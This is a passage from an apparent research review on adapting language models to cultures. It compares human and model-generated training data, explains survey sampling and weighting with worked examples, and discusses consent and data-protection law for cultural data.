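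Nine people (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) did the main annotation. A second group of nine re-rated a sample and largely agreed with them (0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Guo and colleagues had left out controversial topics, such as the niqab, on which people would have disagreed more. When asked whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, a model should answer that some do and many do not, which is a good answer but does not show how many people like it, let alone how many approve of divorce. The study is evidence that careful ratings from a few people can improve a model's answers, but it provides very little evidence about whether those answers represent a population.

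### Survey answers and narratives

Surveys have far more respondents, and developers can reuse their results cheaply. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey answers from ten cultures, each defined by a language and one or two countries. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model, on each culture's answers. They then tested how well each adapter recognised offensive messages in all ten languages. If the model had learned something specific about Korea from the survey, the Korean adapter should have done best on the Korean messages.

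They summarise the results in a distinctiveness score:

D = (1/n) Σ M(i, i) / maxⱼ M(j, i)

M(j, i) is the accuracy of culture j's adapter on culture i's messages, and n is the number of cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean messages and the best adapter scores 40 on them, Korea contributes 0.75 to the average.

The researchers also added narrative text to the survey answers, drawn from Wikipedia articles about each culture and from NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with the norms that apply to them.

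| Training data | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues write that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct, but the scores support this only for NormAd. Wikipedia lowered the score for two of the three models, and using all three sources was never better than using the survey alone. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the adapters are distinct, because ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1. A low score is more informative because it means adapters for other cultures did better than the culture's own.

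By this measure, survey training blurred the differences between cultures most in Llama. The training also taught Llama to answer in the required format more often. Its share of unusable answers fell from 21% to 11%, but its average accuracy also fell, from 30.0 to 28.0. Adding NormAd raised Llama's accuracy by about 11 points but hardly changed Gemma's or Qwen's.

NormAd probably has an advantage because survey questions are general and the same for everyone, while its situations show what people should do. However, spotting offensive messages is very different from both answering survey questions and knowing what to do in a situation. The study did not test whether the adapters gave their own culture's answers to new survey questions, which is what survey training should improve most.

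### Training a model on its own answers

CARE also allows a small comparison between human and machine judgments. Guo and colleagues tried MAPO, a method that takes preferences from the model itself, on the same questions. Averaged over the four models and three languages, human preferences raised scores by 0.38 points and the models' own preferences by 0.27. Human preferences did better in nine of the twelve cases. The machine preferences achieved about 70% of the gain at much lower cost, though they still relied on questions chosen by people.

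In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) had a model write the questions too. In their method, CultureSPA, Llama 3 wrote about 13,000 questions modelled on 260 from the World Values Survey. It answered each one first with no country mentioned, then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept a country's answer only if it differed from the one given without a country, which left 62,127 training examples.

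The researchers reasoned that an answer that changes probably reflects something the model has learned about the country, while an unchanged answer may only be the model's default. In a check that supported this, they trained the model on unchanged answers instead, and it moved closer to countries such as Canada and Australia and away from countries in Asia and Africa.

The gains were small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's average similarity to each country's majority answers rose from 66.2 to 67.3. It reached 68.0 in a variant where the model also took into account how the country relates to others before answering.

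Xu and colleagues also tried Choenni and Shutova's method, which puts five real survey answers to similar questions in the prompt. Without any training, this gave the same average of 67.3, but the two methods helped different countries:

| Country | Prompt naming the country | After CultureSPA training | Prompt with real survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 63.1 | 63.9 | 69.3 |
| Thailand | 67.1 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
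| Nigeria | 60.5 | 62.8 | 58.6 |
| United States | 70.3 | 72.5 | 65.0 |

For India and Thailand, a handful of real answers helped far more than tens of thousands of generated examples. For Nigeria and the United States, real answers made the model worse, so they cannot reliably replace training. Combining the two methods worked better on average than either alone.

### Choosing among generated examples

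If a model can write unlimited examples, a developer might do better to train on only the most useful ones. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) selects examples that are typical of a culture and distinguish it from others.

To find typical responses, a model plays 21 raters: 15 ordinary people, three experts on the culture and three cross-cultural researchers. Each rater estimates how likely it is that the culture in question is, say, Japan, before and after reading the response. The score is

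Δ = log P(culture | question, response) − log P(culture | question)

If the estimate rises from 20% to 60%, the score is log 3. The method averages the raters' scores and adds a score for how much the response differs from those the model writes for other cultures. The model then rewrites the question to bring out such responses more strongly, and the process repeats.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 62.5 out of 100 on five tests after training on 1,000 such examples per culture. It averaged 59.4 when told to play a member of the culture, and 60.4 after training on datasets that people had compiled by hand. For GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, the method scored only one point higher than role-play, 73.4 compared with 72.4.

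The comparison with hand-made data is close to the one the argument needs, and the generated data gave better results. But for Qwen, almost all of the advantage came from one test, in which raters scored replies to questions from PRISM. On the other four tests, the two kinds of data performed about equally well. The generated examples were also more than ten times as long on average, so training on them may have led the model to write fuller replies. The hand-made data consisted mostly of short items about norms and everyday facts, which makes it a poor substitute for people's considered judgments.

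CAReDiO produces its examples without human data, but Yao and colleagues relied on people to test it. The tests draw on surveys and on questions from participants in many countries. Native annotators from the United States, China, Japan and Poland also preferred the trained model's replies to those of competing models. With three annotators per country, this is modest evidence, but it is better than an evaluation by another model.

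### Simulated conversations and value-based personas

People learn much of their culture by watching others and taking part. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tried to imitate this process in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*. Their method, CLCA, starts with social situations that GPT-4 has adapted to one of five countries, for example by moving a scene from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. A large Llama model plays both characters, each of whom has a private goal. GPT-4 then removes poor conversations, leaving 509 across the five countries. Smaller models learn to continue these conversations from each character's side and to explain what the speaker intended.

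The characters are value-based personas, meaning the model receives a description of their values as well as their age and job. The value descriptions express in words each country's scores on Hofstede's dimensions and the cultural map. Characters from China, for instance, are "highly hierarchical" and "moderately secular".

Liu and colleagues tested the models on 44 questions from the World Values Survey, asking them to answer as 1,000 real respondents from each country. They measured the gap between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

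D = Σ p log (p / q)

where p is the share of the model's answers that choose an option, q is the share of people's answers, and 0 means a perfect match. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap fell from 0.601 to 0.511. Individual answers also improved, with 39.7% matching the real respondent's answer, up from 31.6%. Five of the other six models improved less, and one got slightly worse. That model, Qwen2.5-7B, had been closer to the survey before training (0.482) than Llama was afterwards.

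Two further experiments suggest that the social content of the conversations contributed to Llama's gain. Training on conversations about mathematics produced about a fifth of the gain, so practice at conversation alone cannot explain most of it. Training on conversations about cultural facts, such as what Kung Pao chicken is, produced no improvement.

The cultural map comes from the World Values Survey, so the personas already contained a summary of the results that the researchers later used for scoring. This weakens the test, because the improvement may partly reflect the model's ability to reconstruct survey answers from a summary. A developer could still find this useful, but would need the survey first.

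### Generating data from local documents

*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) relies less on what a model learned in training by giving it documents to work from. The dataset has 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. About 7.3 million are reasoning exercises, which a model translated from English for the Indian languages. For most of the rest, a large Qwen model generated questions, answers, stories and dialogues from Wikipedia pages in the language concerned. The researchers also collected about 26,800 pages on Indian festivals, food, crafts and similar subjects.

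This method can supply facts that the model being trained never learned, if someone has written them down. Chitale and colleagues warn that Wikipedia may favour well-documented urban practices over those of villages and minorities.

Native speakers rated 2,000 items on several criteria and gave the lowest mark only 27 times in 10,000 ratings. The researchers paid $2 per item, so having people check all 9.5 million items at that rate would cost $19 million. GPT-4o was a poor replacement because it agreed with the human raters only 45% to 60% of the time on fluency and on whether characters stayed consistent, although it agreed 96% to 98% of the time on whether text was toxic.

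Chitale and colleagues nevertheless used GPT-4o to judge models on their test of practical questions from Indian communities. The best UPDESH model won 71% of its comparisons with other models. A model trained on IndicAlign, an earlier mixture of translated, Wikipedia-based and crowdsourced material, won 67%. A model trained only on UPDESH's translated exercises won 46%, and one trained only on its material generated from Wikipedia won 52%. The local documents therefore seem to have helped a little, but a judge with such limited agreement on nuance may not be able to measure differences this small. The test also did not cover values.

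### Stereotypes, lost variety and circular tests

The main advantage of generated data is its low price. Guo and colleagues paid their Chinese and Arab annotators $18 an hour, while a model can write thousands of examples overnight. Generated data can also cover situations that no survey includes. The gains above are mostly small, but they weaken the claim that only people can supply useful training data.

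Stereotypes are the most obvious risk. In one of CLCA's Chinese conversations, a security guard in a shopping centre tells a tourist where to find the toilet and then offers to escort him there. The model-generated explanation for this odd offer is that Chinese culture requires respect towards an older person, although the tourist is 45 and the guard is 35. Liu and colleagues had people from each country check only five conversations per culture, and evaluators sometimes gave the same conversation opposite ratings. They accepted 92% of the explanations that appealed to Japanese culture but only 61% of those about German culture.

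Selecting for distinctiveness could make stereotypes worse, because a method that selects whatever separates Japan from South Korea will tend to discard the many things that Japanese people share with their neighbours. Selecting for agreement among simulated raters removes the questions on which members of a culture disagree. CAReDiO uses "representative" to mean typical, but a sample that represents a population must also include people who are not typical.

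Variety can shrink even without such selection. The simulated respondents in the Re3Culture study varied less than real people did, and a model trained on any number of their answers would probably learn the same narrow range.

Circular testing makes these faults hard to see. CultureSPA took both its seed questions and its scoring answers from the same survey. The risk is greater when a model also judges the results. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tests whether a model can work out the norms of a simulated local, who grants a request only if the model behaves properly. A judge model then scores the conversation. The 1,264 scenarios use norms that people documented, but models determine what following a norm looks like in practice, so a model could score well by conforming to a caricature of the culture.

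Generated data also needs a source of knowledge, which can be the model being trained, a larger model or documents. When Liu and colleagues replaced the Llama model that wrote their conversations with a smaller Qwen model, Llama 3.1 8B's gap from the survey after training was 0.562 instead of 0.511. None of these sources is available for a community that has few documents and that no model represents accurately.

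### A decisive experiment

To test whether generated data can replace local data, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same questions and change only who answers them. One copy would learn from the answers of a broad sample of local people. A second would learn from the answers of a model playing those same people, given their ages, regions and education levels. A third would learn from the answers of people in another country, which would show how much of the gain comes from human answers in general. A fourth would receive no training, only the best available prompt that includes some survey results.

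Local people should choose the questions, because a model may leave out the subjects it has the least information about. The examples should be similar in length, and the researchers should repeat each training run several times. None of the studies above meets these conditions. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, for example, the generated and hand-made examples differed in both content and length.

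Local people who had contributed nothing to the training data would then judge the models' replies without knowing which model produced them. They would also answer new opinion questions, so the researchers could compare the spread of answers as well as the most common one. Comparing the two kinds of data at equal cost, as well as in equal amounts, would be worthwhile. If 10,000 generated examples work as well as 1,000 human ones and cost a tenth as much, most developers should choose the generated ones.

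The experiment would need to cover at least one country that models describe accurately, such as Japan, and one community that they describe poorly. On current evidence, generated data would probably come close to human data in Japan, at least on customs. It is more likely to fail for a sparsely documented community, but researchers have mostly tested better-documented ones. Liu and colleagues chose widely documented cultures and suggested that future work on others collect more data from real people.

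## What makes a sample of a population representative

An experiment like this, or any cultural target or test, needs a broad sample of local people. Researchers who call a sample "representative" may mean that its members belong to the right population, that they cover its subgroups, or that each subgroup appears in the right proportion. A sample can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

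Suppose a developer wants to know what Kenyans think about divorce. Three hundred students at one university in Nairobi belong to the population but leave out most of its subgroups. A sample of ten people from each of Kenya's 47 counties covers every region but overrepresents the small counties. Three hundred Kenyan emigrants in London could be matched to Kenya's census by age and sex, but they aren't part of the population the developer is asking about.

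Wrong proportions are the easiest fault to repair, because the developer can weight some answers more than others, but weighting cannot make up for a subgroup that is missing from the sample. What a sample needs also depends on its purpose. Good coverage may be enough to learn what situations people face and how they reason about them, and Yao and colleagues aimed for this in their four Asian cultures. An estimate that 58% of a country accepts divorce also needs correct proportions.

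### How pollsters choose people

Strictly, a sample is representative if a researcher can use it to estimate the distribution of a population's answers with a known and tolerable error. The standard method is probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

Few countries have a complete list of residents, so pollsters usually draw the sample in stages. According to Shankar and colleagues, the Pew Research Center surveyed 12 Asian countries and territories by dividing each into units such as provinces, picking locations within them at random, and then selecting households by a fixed system. In such surveys, the interviewer often chooses one adult per household by a rule such as whose birthday comes next.

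Suppose a village had a 1 in 100 chance of selection and each household in it a 1 in 50 chance. A woman who lives there with three other adults had a chance of

1/100 × 1/50 × 1/4 = 1/20,000

She therefore represents 20,000 adults. The man next door, who lives alone, was four times as likely to be selected, so he represents only 5,000. Pollsters call these numbers design weights.

In a quota sample, the interviewer has to find, say, ten women over 50 and twelve men under 30, but may choose which ones. This is cheaper than random sampling, but nobody can calculate anyone's chance of selection. Interviewers also tend to find people who are at home, friendly and close to the road. In volunteer panels such as Prolific, the members select themselves by signing up. A researcher can match them to the census by age and sex and still not know how they differ from people who don't join.

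Even probability samples miss people. Groups such as prisoners, soldiers in barracks, hospital patients and residents of dangerous regions often have no chance of being selected. Other people are selected but are out when the interviewer calls, or refuse to take part. The Pew Research Center's survey of India (2022) missed unusually few people in either way, covering an estimated 98% of adults and getting a response from 86% of those it selected.

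The 14% who did not answer can still change the result. Suppose 60% of those who did answer agree with a statement. The true figure is 52% if all the others would have disagreed and 66% if they would all have agreed. The true figure is seldom close to either extreme, but with a response rate of 30% the same calculation gives a range from 18% to 88%.

### A worked example of weighting

Imagine a country where 60% of adults live in rural areas. A developer surveys 1,000 people online and gets only 100 rural respondents. To find each group's weight, she divides its share of the population by its share of the sample:

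| Group | Share of population | Respondents | Weight | Agree with a statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 60% | 100 | 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 | 70% |
| Urban | 40% | 900 | 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 | 40% |

Without weights, 70 rural and 360 urban people agree, which is 43% of the sample. With weights, the result is

0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 40% = 58%

Weighting has corrected an error of 15 percentage points, but at a price. The estimate now depends heavily on 100 people, so chance affects it more. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give about the same precision:

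n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (100 × 6² + 900 × 0.44²) ≈ 265

Suppose 60% of a population is rural, but a survey of 1,000 people includes only 100 rural respondents. Weighting their answers to match the population raises the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 6. A developer who repeats those answers until they make up 60% of the training data faces a similar problem, because the model may learn the personal quirks of 100 people.

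The calculation assumes that rural people who are online think like rural people who are not. Suppose instead that only 50% of the rural people online agree, while the figure for all rural people is still 70%. The weighted result is now

0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 40% = 46%

The true figure is still 58%. If a quarter of rural people are online, about 77% of those who are offline must agree, and the survey reached none of them.

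The developer could not detect this error from the data, because the weighted sample matches the census exactly on where people live. A larger sample would only make the result more misleading, since 100,000 respondents recruited in the same way would still give 46%, with a margin of error of less than 1 point. The developer would do better to send interviewers to 200 randomly chosen rural adults. If she combined their answers with those of the 900 urban respondents, her estimate would be centred on 58%, with a margin of about 4 points, or somewhat more if the interviews were concentrated in a few villages. In a country where many people are offline, a few hundred in-person interviews can be more useful than any number of online responses.

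### The World Values Survey in the field

The World Values Survey, the best-known source of cultural targets, relies mainly on interviews in people's homes. Until 2012 it required at least 1,000 respondents per country. For the wave that began in 2017, it required an effective sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million people and at least 1,500 in large, diverse ones such as China and Brazil. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned smaller samples than the survey required.

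The change matters because neighbours tend to give similar answers, so 20 interviews in one village contain less information than 20 in different places. If interviewers visit m people in each place, and ρ measures how alike their answers are, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 people per place and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so an effective sample of 1,200 takes 2,340 interviews. The World Values Survey Association (2024) required national teams to calculate how many interviews they needed and to document each stage of selection. Its scientific committee had to approve the design before work began.

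Fieldwork rules are meant to stop interviewers from settling for whoever is easiest to find. Older guidelines kept by the IHSN, an international network of survey archives, forbid teams with a full probability sample from replacing people they cannot reach. If interviewers replace people who work late with neighbours who are at home, the sample is the right size but includes too few people who work late. The World Values Survey Association reports that interviewers for the seventh wave in Russia tried each household at least three times, on different days and at different hours, and that the polling company in South Korea telephoned 30% of respondents afterwards to verify their answers.

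In India, the World Values Survey of 2006–07 interviewed 2,000 people in ten languages, in states with 97% of the population. The plan for the next round, *India Segment*, set a target sample of 19,444 people from 320 of the 543 parliamentary constituencies and expected 11,000 to 13,000 completed interviews. The technical record, *WV6_Results*, lists 4,078 respondents, leaves the fieldwork dates blank and gives the survey procedure as "missing". Its estimated error of 1.6 points is about right for a simple random sample of that size, so it probably does not account for clustering.

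The eighth wave of the World Values Survey interviewed 2,306 people in Indonesia. Women made up 59% of the sample, although national teams are supposed to follow the census. The sample included 215 people from South Sulawesi and 214 from East Java, which has more than four times the population. Weights can correct both imbalances, but they cannot add opinions from Aceh, the only province that enforces Islamic criminal law, because the sample's 18 provinces do not include it.

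The survey is still useful despite these flaws. Its published methods are detailed enough for outsiders to find the flaws, and its sample includes people who have never used a chatbot. But developers should read the technical report for a country before treating the survey's figures for that country as exact.

### People who rate chatbots

Preference data comes from much narrower samples. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to widen them with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruiting 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023. They matched the British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, though they later found some skew even there. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies to keep a few countries from dominating each region, and balanced them by gender where they could. More than 65% of all participants were white, and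 over 40% came from Britain or the United States (*PLURAL*).

PRISM also shows how the choice of sample affects the people outside it. Kirk and colleagues let small groups of American participants choose one language model for everyone, the one the group had rated highest, and then checked how well it suited the rest. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others liked less. Groups of 100 men chose less well for the whole sample than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white people chose better than mixed groups for the sample as a whole but worse for people who were not white, a loss that a developer would miss by looking only at average satisfaction.

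Researchers at Meta later built a much larger dataset, Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, and their choices ranged widely across the cultural map in all five countries. The English responses of 21 language models fell almost entirely in the map's secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

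A data-labelling company recruited a separate group of 3,603 annotators in the same countries, who made the 233,319 comparisons in the dataset. The researchers wanted the annotators to resemble users of generative AI, who are younger and better connected than adults in general, but did not fully achieve even that. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked written explanations in that language.

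Zhang and colleagues recruited more people from the missing groups and selected a subset of 2,215 annotators, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity to within 10 percentage points. They could not balance education, and about 74% of the Indian annotators in the subset had completed post-secondary education. They warn against treating the subset as fully representative, but other developers who download the data can easily miss the warning.

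Annotators can only choose among the responses they see, so a representative sample of people also needs a suitable range of options. In one study, when a model wrote four responses independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one with traditional values. Given any of the other sets, a devout annotator would have to choose among secular answers, and researchers could infer little about her faith from her choice. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the share to 60%.

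### Larger datasets without larger samples

Some datasets from 2026 have far more examples, but their makers still had to choose whom to survey. *PLURAL* contains about 500,000 machine-written comparisons based on the survey answers of 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries. The researchers sampled by sex, age and education, and found in simulations that 100 people are enough to reproduce a country's mix of these traits. Estimating opinions takes more people, because with 100 respondents the margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 10 percentage points, however many examples a model writes from their answers.

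Volunteer panels also limited the test of the finished models. The researchers wanted people from five countries to judge the responses, but Prolific did not have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. The panels in India, Brazil and Japan were too small to represent national opinion directly, so the researchers asked participants which response was more typical of their country's values. The answers are therefore evidence of what participants think their country's values are, rather than of their own values.

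In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used advertising records instead of asking people questions. They built 50 million training examples from data on which American states, age groups and genders saw each of about 1.5 million advertisements on Meta's platforms. They divided each group's figures by its share of the population in the 2020 census, to separate interest from group size. Groups that saw similar advertisements also tended to have similar opinions in Pew's surveys, with a correlation of 0.87 for states and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender.

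This method makes clever use of existing data and avoids the falling response rates that trouble pollsters. But the census correction, like the weights in the example above, adjusts for the size of each group and cannot add people who do not use Facebook or Instagram. The method would probably be least reliable in countries where many people are offline. Advertisers also choose whom to target, so a group may see an advertisement because a company expected that group to be interested.

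### Whether a question means the same in two countries

Even two perfect samples may not be comparable if the surveys were offered in different languages. In India, only Hindi passes the World Values Survey's 15% threshold for translation, so a team that did the minimum would leave out Tamil and Bengali, each with tens of millions of speakers, while Pew used 16 languages. According to Liu and colleagues' study of global opinion, national teams reuse the old translations of repeated questions so that a change in wording is not mistaken for a change in opinion.

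Comparing people with models adds another translation. Pew's public files give the questions only in English, so Shankar and colleagues paid translators to put them back into Asian languages. They checked the translations carefully by having several translators do the same questions, but the models still answered wording that no respondent had heard. The Indian questions were also available to the models only in English and Hindi.

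Some people agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because they want the interview to end. Suppose opinion on a statement is evenly divided in two countries, but 20% of people in one and 5% in the other agree with everything. The survey will find 60% agreement in the first country and 52.5% in the second, a gap that has nothing to do with the subject. A simple remedy is to give half the respondents the opposite statement. If a is the share who agree with everything and p is the share of the others who agree with the original statement, the two results add up to

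[a + (1 − a)p] + [a + (1 − a)(1 − p)] = 1 + a

In the first country, 60% agree with each version, for a total of 120%. The extra 20% is the share of people who agree with everything.

Fear of the authorities can push respondents towards the official answer, and this bias is harder to correct. Pollsters sometimes use a list experiment, in which half the respondents see three harmless statements and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the two groups average 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which ones. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error might be 11 points, compared with 3 for a direct question.

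The presence of an interviewer or a relative can also change people's answers. A young wife may give a different answer about divorce when her mother-in-law is in the room, and many people hesitate to tell a stranger that they never pray. Postal and online questionnaires offer more privacy but reach different people. The World Values Survey Association reports that one national team that worked by post in the seventh wave expected too many older respondents and too few younger ones. According to the Association's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*, some countries are expected to interview in person in the eighth wave, and others to use self-completion or a mixture. If people who answer online in one country seem more tolerant of divorce than people interviewed in person in a neighbouring country, the difference may partly reflect the greater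 privacy of the online questionnaire.

Countries can still be compared despite these problems. Large differences that appear in several questions with different wordings are unlikely to come from translation or politeness alone. Small differences are a poor basis for deciding that a model is closer to one country than to another.

### Regions, castes and generations

A national sample can be sound and still reveal little about the groups within a country. For an evenly divided question and a margin of error of 5 points, a simple random sample needs

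n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 384

people. That number applies to each group a developer wants to describe separately, so it multiplies with every division. For India's 28 states, the totals are:

| Separate estimates for | Groups | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 1 | 384 |
| Each state | 28 | 10,752 |
| Men and women in each state | 56 | 21,504 |
| Four age groups of each sex in each state | 224 | 86,016 |

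The Indian plan for 2012 was to conduct 11,000 to 13,000 interviews, which would have been about enough to describe each state. The record lists 4,078, an average of 146 per state, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points at the state level.

Small groups are hard to study with a simple random sample. Jains make up about 0.4% of India's population, so such a sample would need 96,000 people to include 384 Jains. The Pew Research Center designed its Indian survey so that it could analyse Jains, Buddhists and Sikhs separately, as well as the larger religions. The usual method is to interview extra people in places where a small group is concentrated, then give their answers less weight in the national result. A statistical model can instead estimate a small group's opinions from those of similar people elsewhere. This needs fewer interviews, but it will miss whatever makes the group unusual.

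Developers also need to know how large each group is, and official statistics may not include this. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had to use stand-ins for ethnicity. In France they divided people into immigrants and non-immigrants, and in India into Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other. An Indian sample can match those proportions yet contain hardly any Muslims or Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable. Balancing traits one at a time can also hide gaps. A sample may have enough women and enough people over 55 but almost no women over 55.

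Nobody can sample every combination of traits, so developers have to choose the divisions that matter for the subject. Region is an obvious choice for Indian customs, because people in the regions that Madhusudan and colleagues compared often disagreed. Age may matter more for opinions on marriage, and in Yao and colleagues' data, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures did. A small pilot survey can show which groups answer differently before a developer pays for thousands of interviews.

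### How often to ask again

A survey also goes out of date. The World Values Survey aims for a new wave every five years, but the work often takes longer. The seventh wave nominally ended in 2022, but its interviews in India date from 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to finish in 2026, but *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, now gives the end of 2028. Until then, developers who need figures for many countries will often be using answers from before the pandemic.

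Models seem to keep up with slow changes in opinion. Liu and colleagues compared them with people's answers to 75 questions that appeared in three survey waves between 2005 and 2022, and found that the models were closest to the most recent opinions. Because the waves were several years apart, the comparison cannot show whether a model is two or three years behind.

How often to repeat a survey depends on how fast opinion moves and how small a change the survey can detect. With effective samples of 1,200 each time, the margin of error on the change between two surveys is

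1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 1,200) ≈ 4 percentage points

If acceptance of divorce rises by 1 point a year, an annual survey will mostly record noise, and a survey every four or five years is about right. Opinions on immigration or a government can move by 10 points within months, so they need more frequent surveys, which can be shorter.

Interviewing the same people again can detect smaller changes, because each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones. If people's answers in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error for the change falls from 4 points to about 2.5. Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes a Dutch project that does this, with interviews in 2012, 2020 and 2026. Such a panel can also show whether individuals have changed their minds or younger people with different views have replaced older ones. It needs new members to stay representative, because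 the original ones age, move away and drop out.

Cost limits representative sampling. The Policy Institute at King's, in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, reports a £1 million grant for the 2026 British survey, which will use a random probability sample. A developer who needs current answers from dozens of countries could use the large surveys as a baseline and more often ask a few questions whose answers change quickly, with enough in-person interviews to check the responses of people she can only reach online.

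## Consent, ownership and community control

A good sample depends on people agreeing to take part, and someone whose answers will train a model agrees to more than someone who answers a poll. Informed consent means that a person freely permits a use of her data after learning what it involves. If a researcher asks a woman in western Kenya to record her views on divorce, he should tell her who is collecting and paying for the recordings, whether her words will train a model or only test one, who else can obtain them, whether a company may profit from them, and how she can withdraw. She must also be able to refuse without losing anything, which is doubtful if the request comes through her employer or pastor.

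### Later uses and withdrawal

A pollster can tell respondents fairly exactly how their answers will be used, because the answers will become part of a published percentage. A developer often cannot be this exact with people who contribute data, because others will copy the data and use it for purposes that do not exist yet. For example, someone who recorded sentences in 2017 to help build dictation software could hardly have expected that programs would later imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech.

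*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages. The speakers signed consent contracts. The researchers published the recordings under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the source. The researchers also added a statement restricting uses such as voice cloning, but the licence does not allow extra restrictions, so the statement probably works only as a request.

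A researcher can ask for broad consent, which covers future uses but tells people little about them, or for narrow consent, which is better informed but means she has to ask again for each new use. To ask again, she has to keep everyone's contact details, which is itself a privacy risk.

Withdrawing data from a trained model is harder still. After a survey, the researcher can delete a person's answers and recalculate the table. Training, however, spreads the effect of each example over billions of weights, and later adjustments build on earlier ones, so nobody can subtract one person's contribution. The only sure way to remove it is to train the model again without it, which for the larger Olmo 3 model would mean repeating 47 days of pretraining. Methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data,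 but verifying that nothing remains is difficult.

Communities have even less control over their data once people have downloaded copies of a model trained on it. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain and re-release its speech recogniser Whisper without the Māori language. The request appeared on the page of an English-only version, and someone pointed out in a reply that the multilingual versions were elsewhere. Even if OpenAI had agreed, it could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

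A developer can make withdrawal easier by training a separate adapter, or set of add-on weights, on each community's data. When someone withdraws, she can delete the adapter or retrain it with little compute. This stops working once others have copied the adapter or trained new models on its output.

### Public text and protected beliefs

Developers who scrape the web do not ask anyone's permission. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, report in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023) that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to a passage by Te Hiku's team in *Cultural Case Study*, the audio included 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian, and OpenAI did not say in its paper exactly where those recordings came from.

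People who post in public accept that strangers may read or hear them, but that does not mean they agree to let a company build a product from their words. But nobody could contact every author of several trillion words. Requiring every author's consent would favour text whose owners are easy to find, such as newspapers and publishers, over forum posts where ordinary people argue about marriage.

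The law in many places treats beliefs as especially sensitive. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or ethnic origin, and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, certain research with safeguards, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Answers to a questionnaire about God, abortion and military rule fall under Article 9 if they can be traced to individuals. The last exception may cover a Muslim's public post about her own faith, but it does not cover a post about her faith by her neighbour.

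People can withdraw consent under the GDPR at any time, though this does not make earlier processing unlawful. European regulators judge case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but removing names may not be enough to make data anonymous. For example, an age, a district, a caste and a paragraph explaining why someone left her husband can identify her to people in her town.

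India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for beliefs, so it gives a person's religion the same protection as their telephone number. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. The act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so its consent requirements don't apply to scraping that data. Rules issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to comply with most of the act.

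African laws are often closer to the European one. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts the use of data on religious or philosophical beliefs and political persuasion, and Nigeria's 2023 act lists religion and political opinions as sensitive. Kenya's 2019 act covers conscience and belief but not political opinion. A developer who runs one survey in Lagos, Nairobi and Delhi has different legal duties for the same question.

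Legal permission is a low standard when an answer could get someone arrested. For political text, *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) recommends review boards that include community members, clear rules on consent and access, and a way for people to seek redress. A review board offers little protection if the government that people fear can order it to hand over the data.

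### Knowledge that belongs to a group

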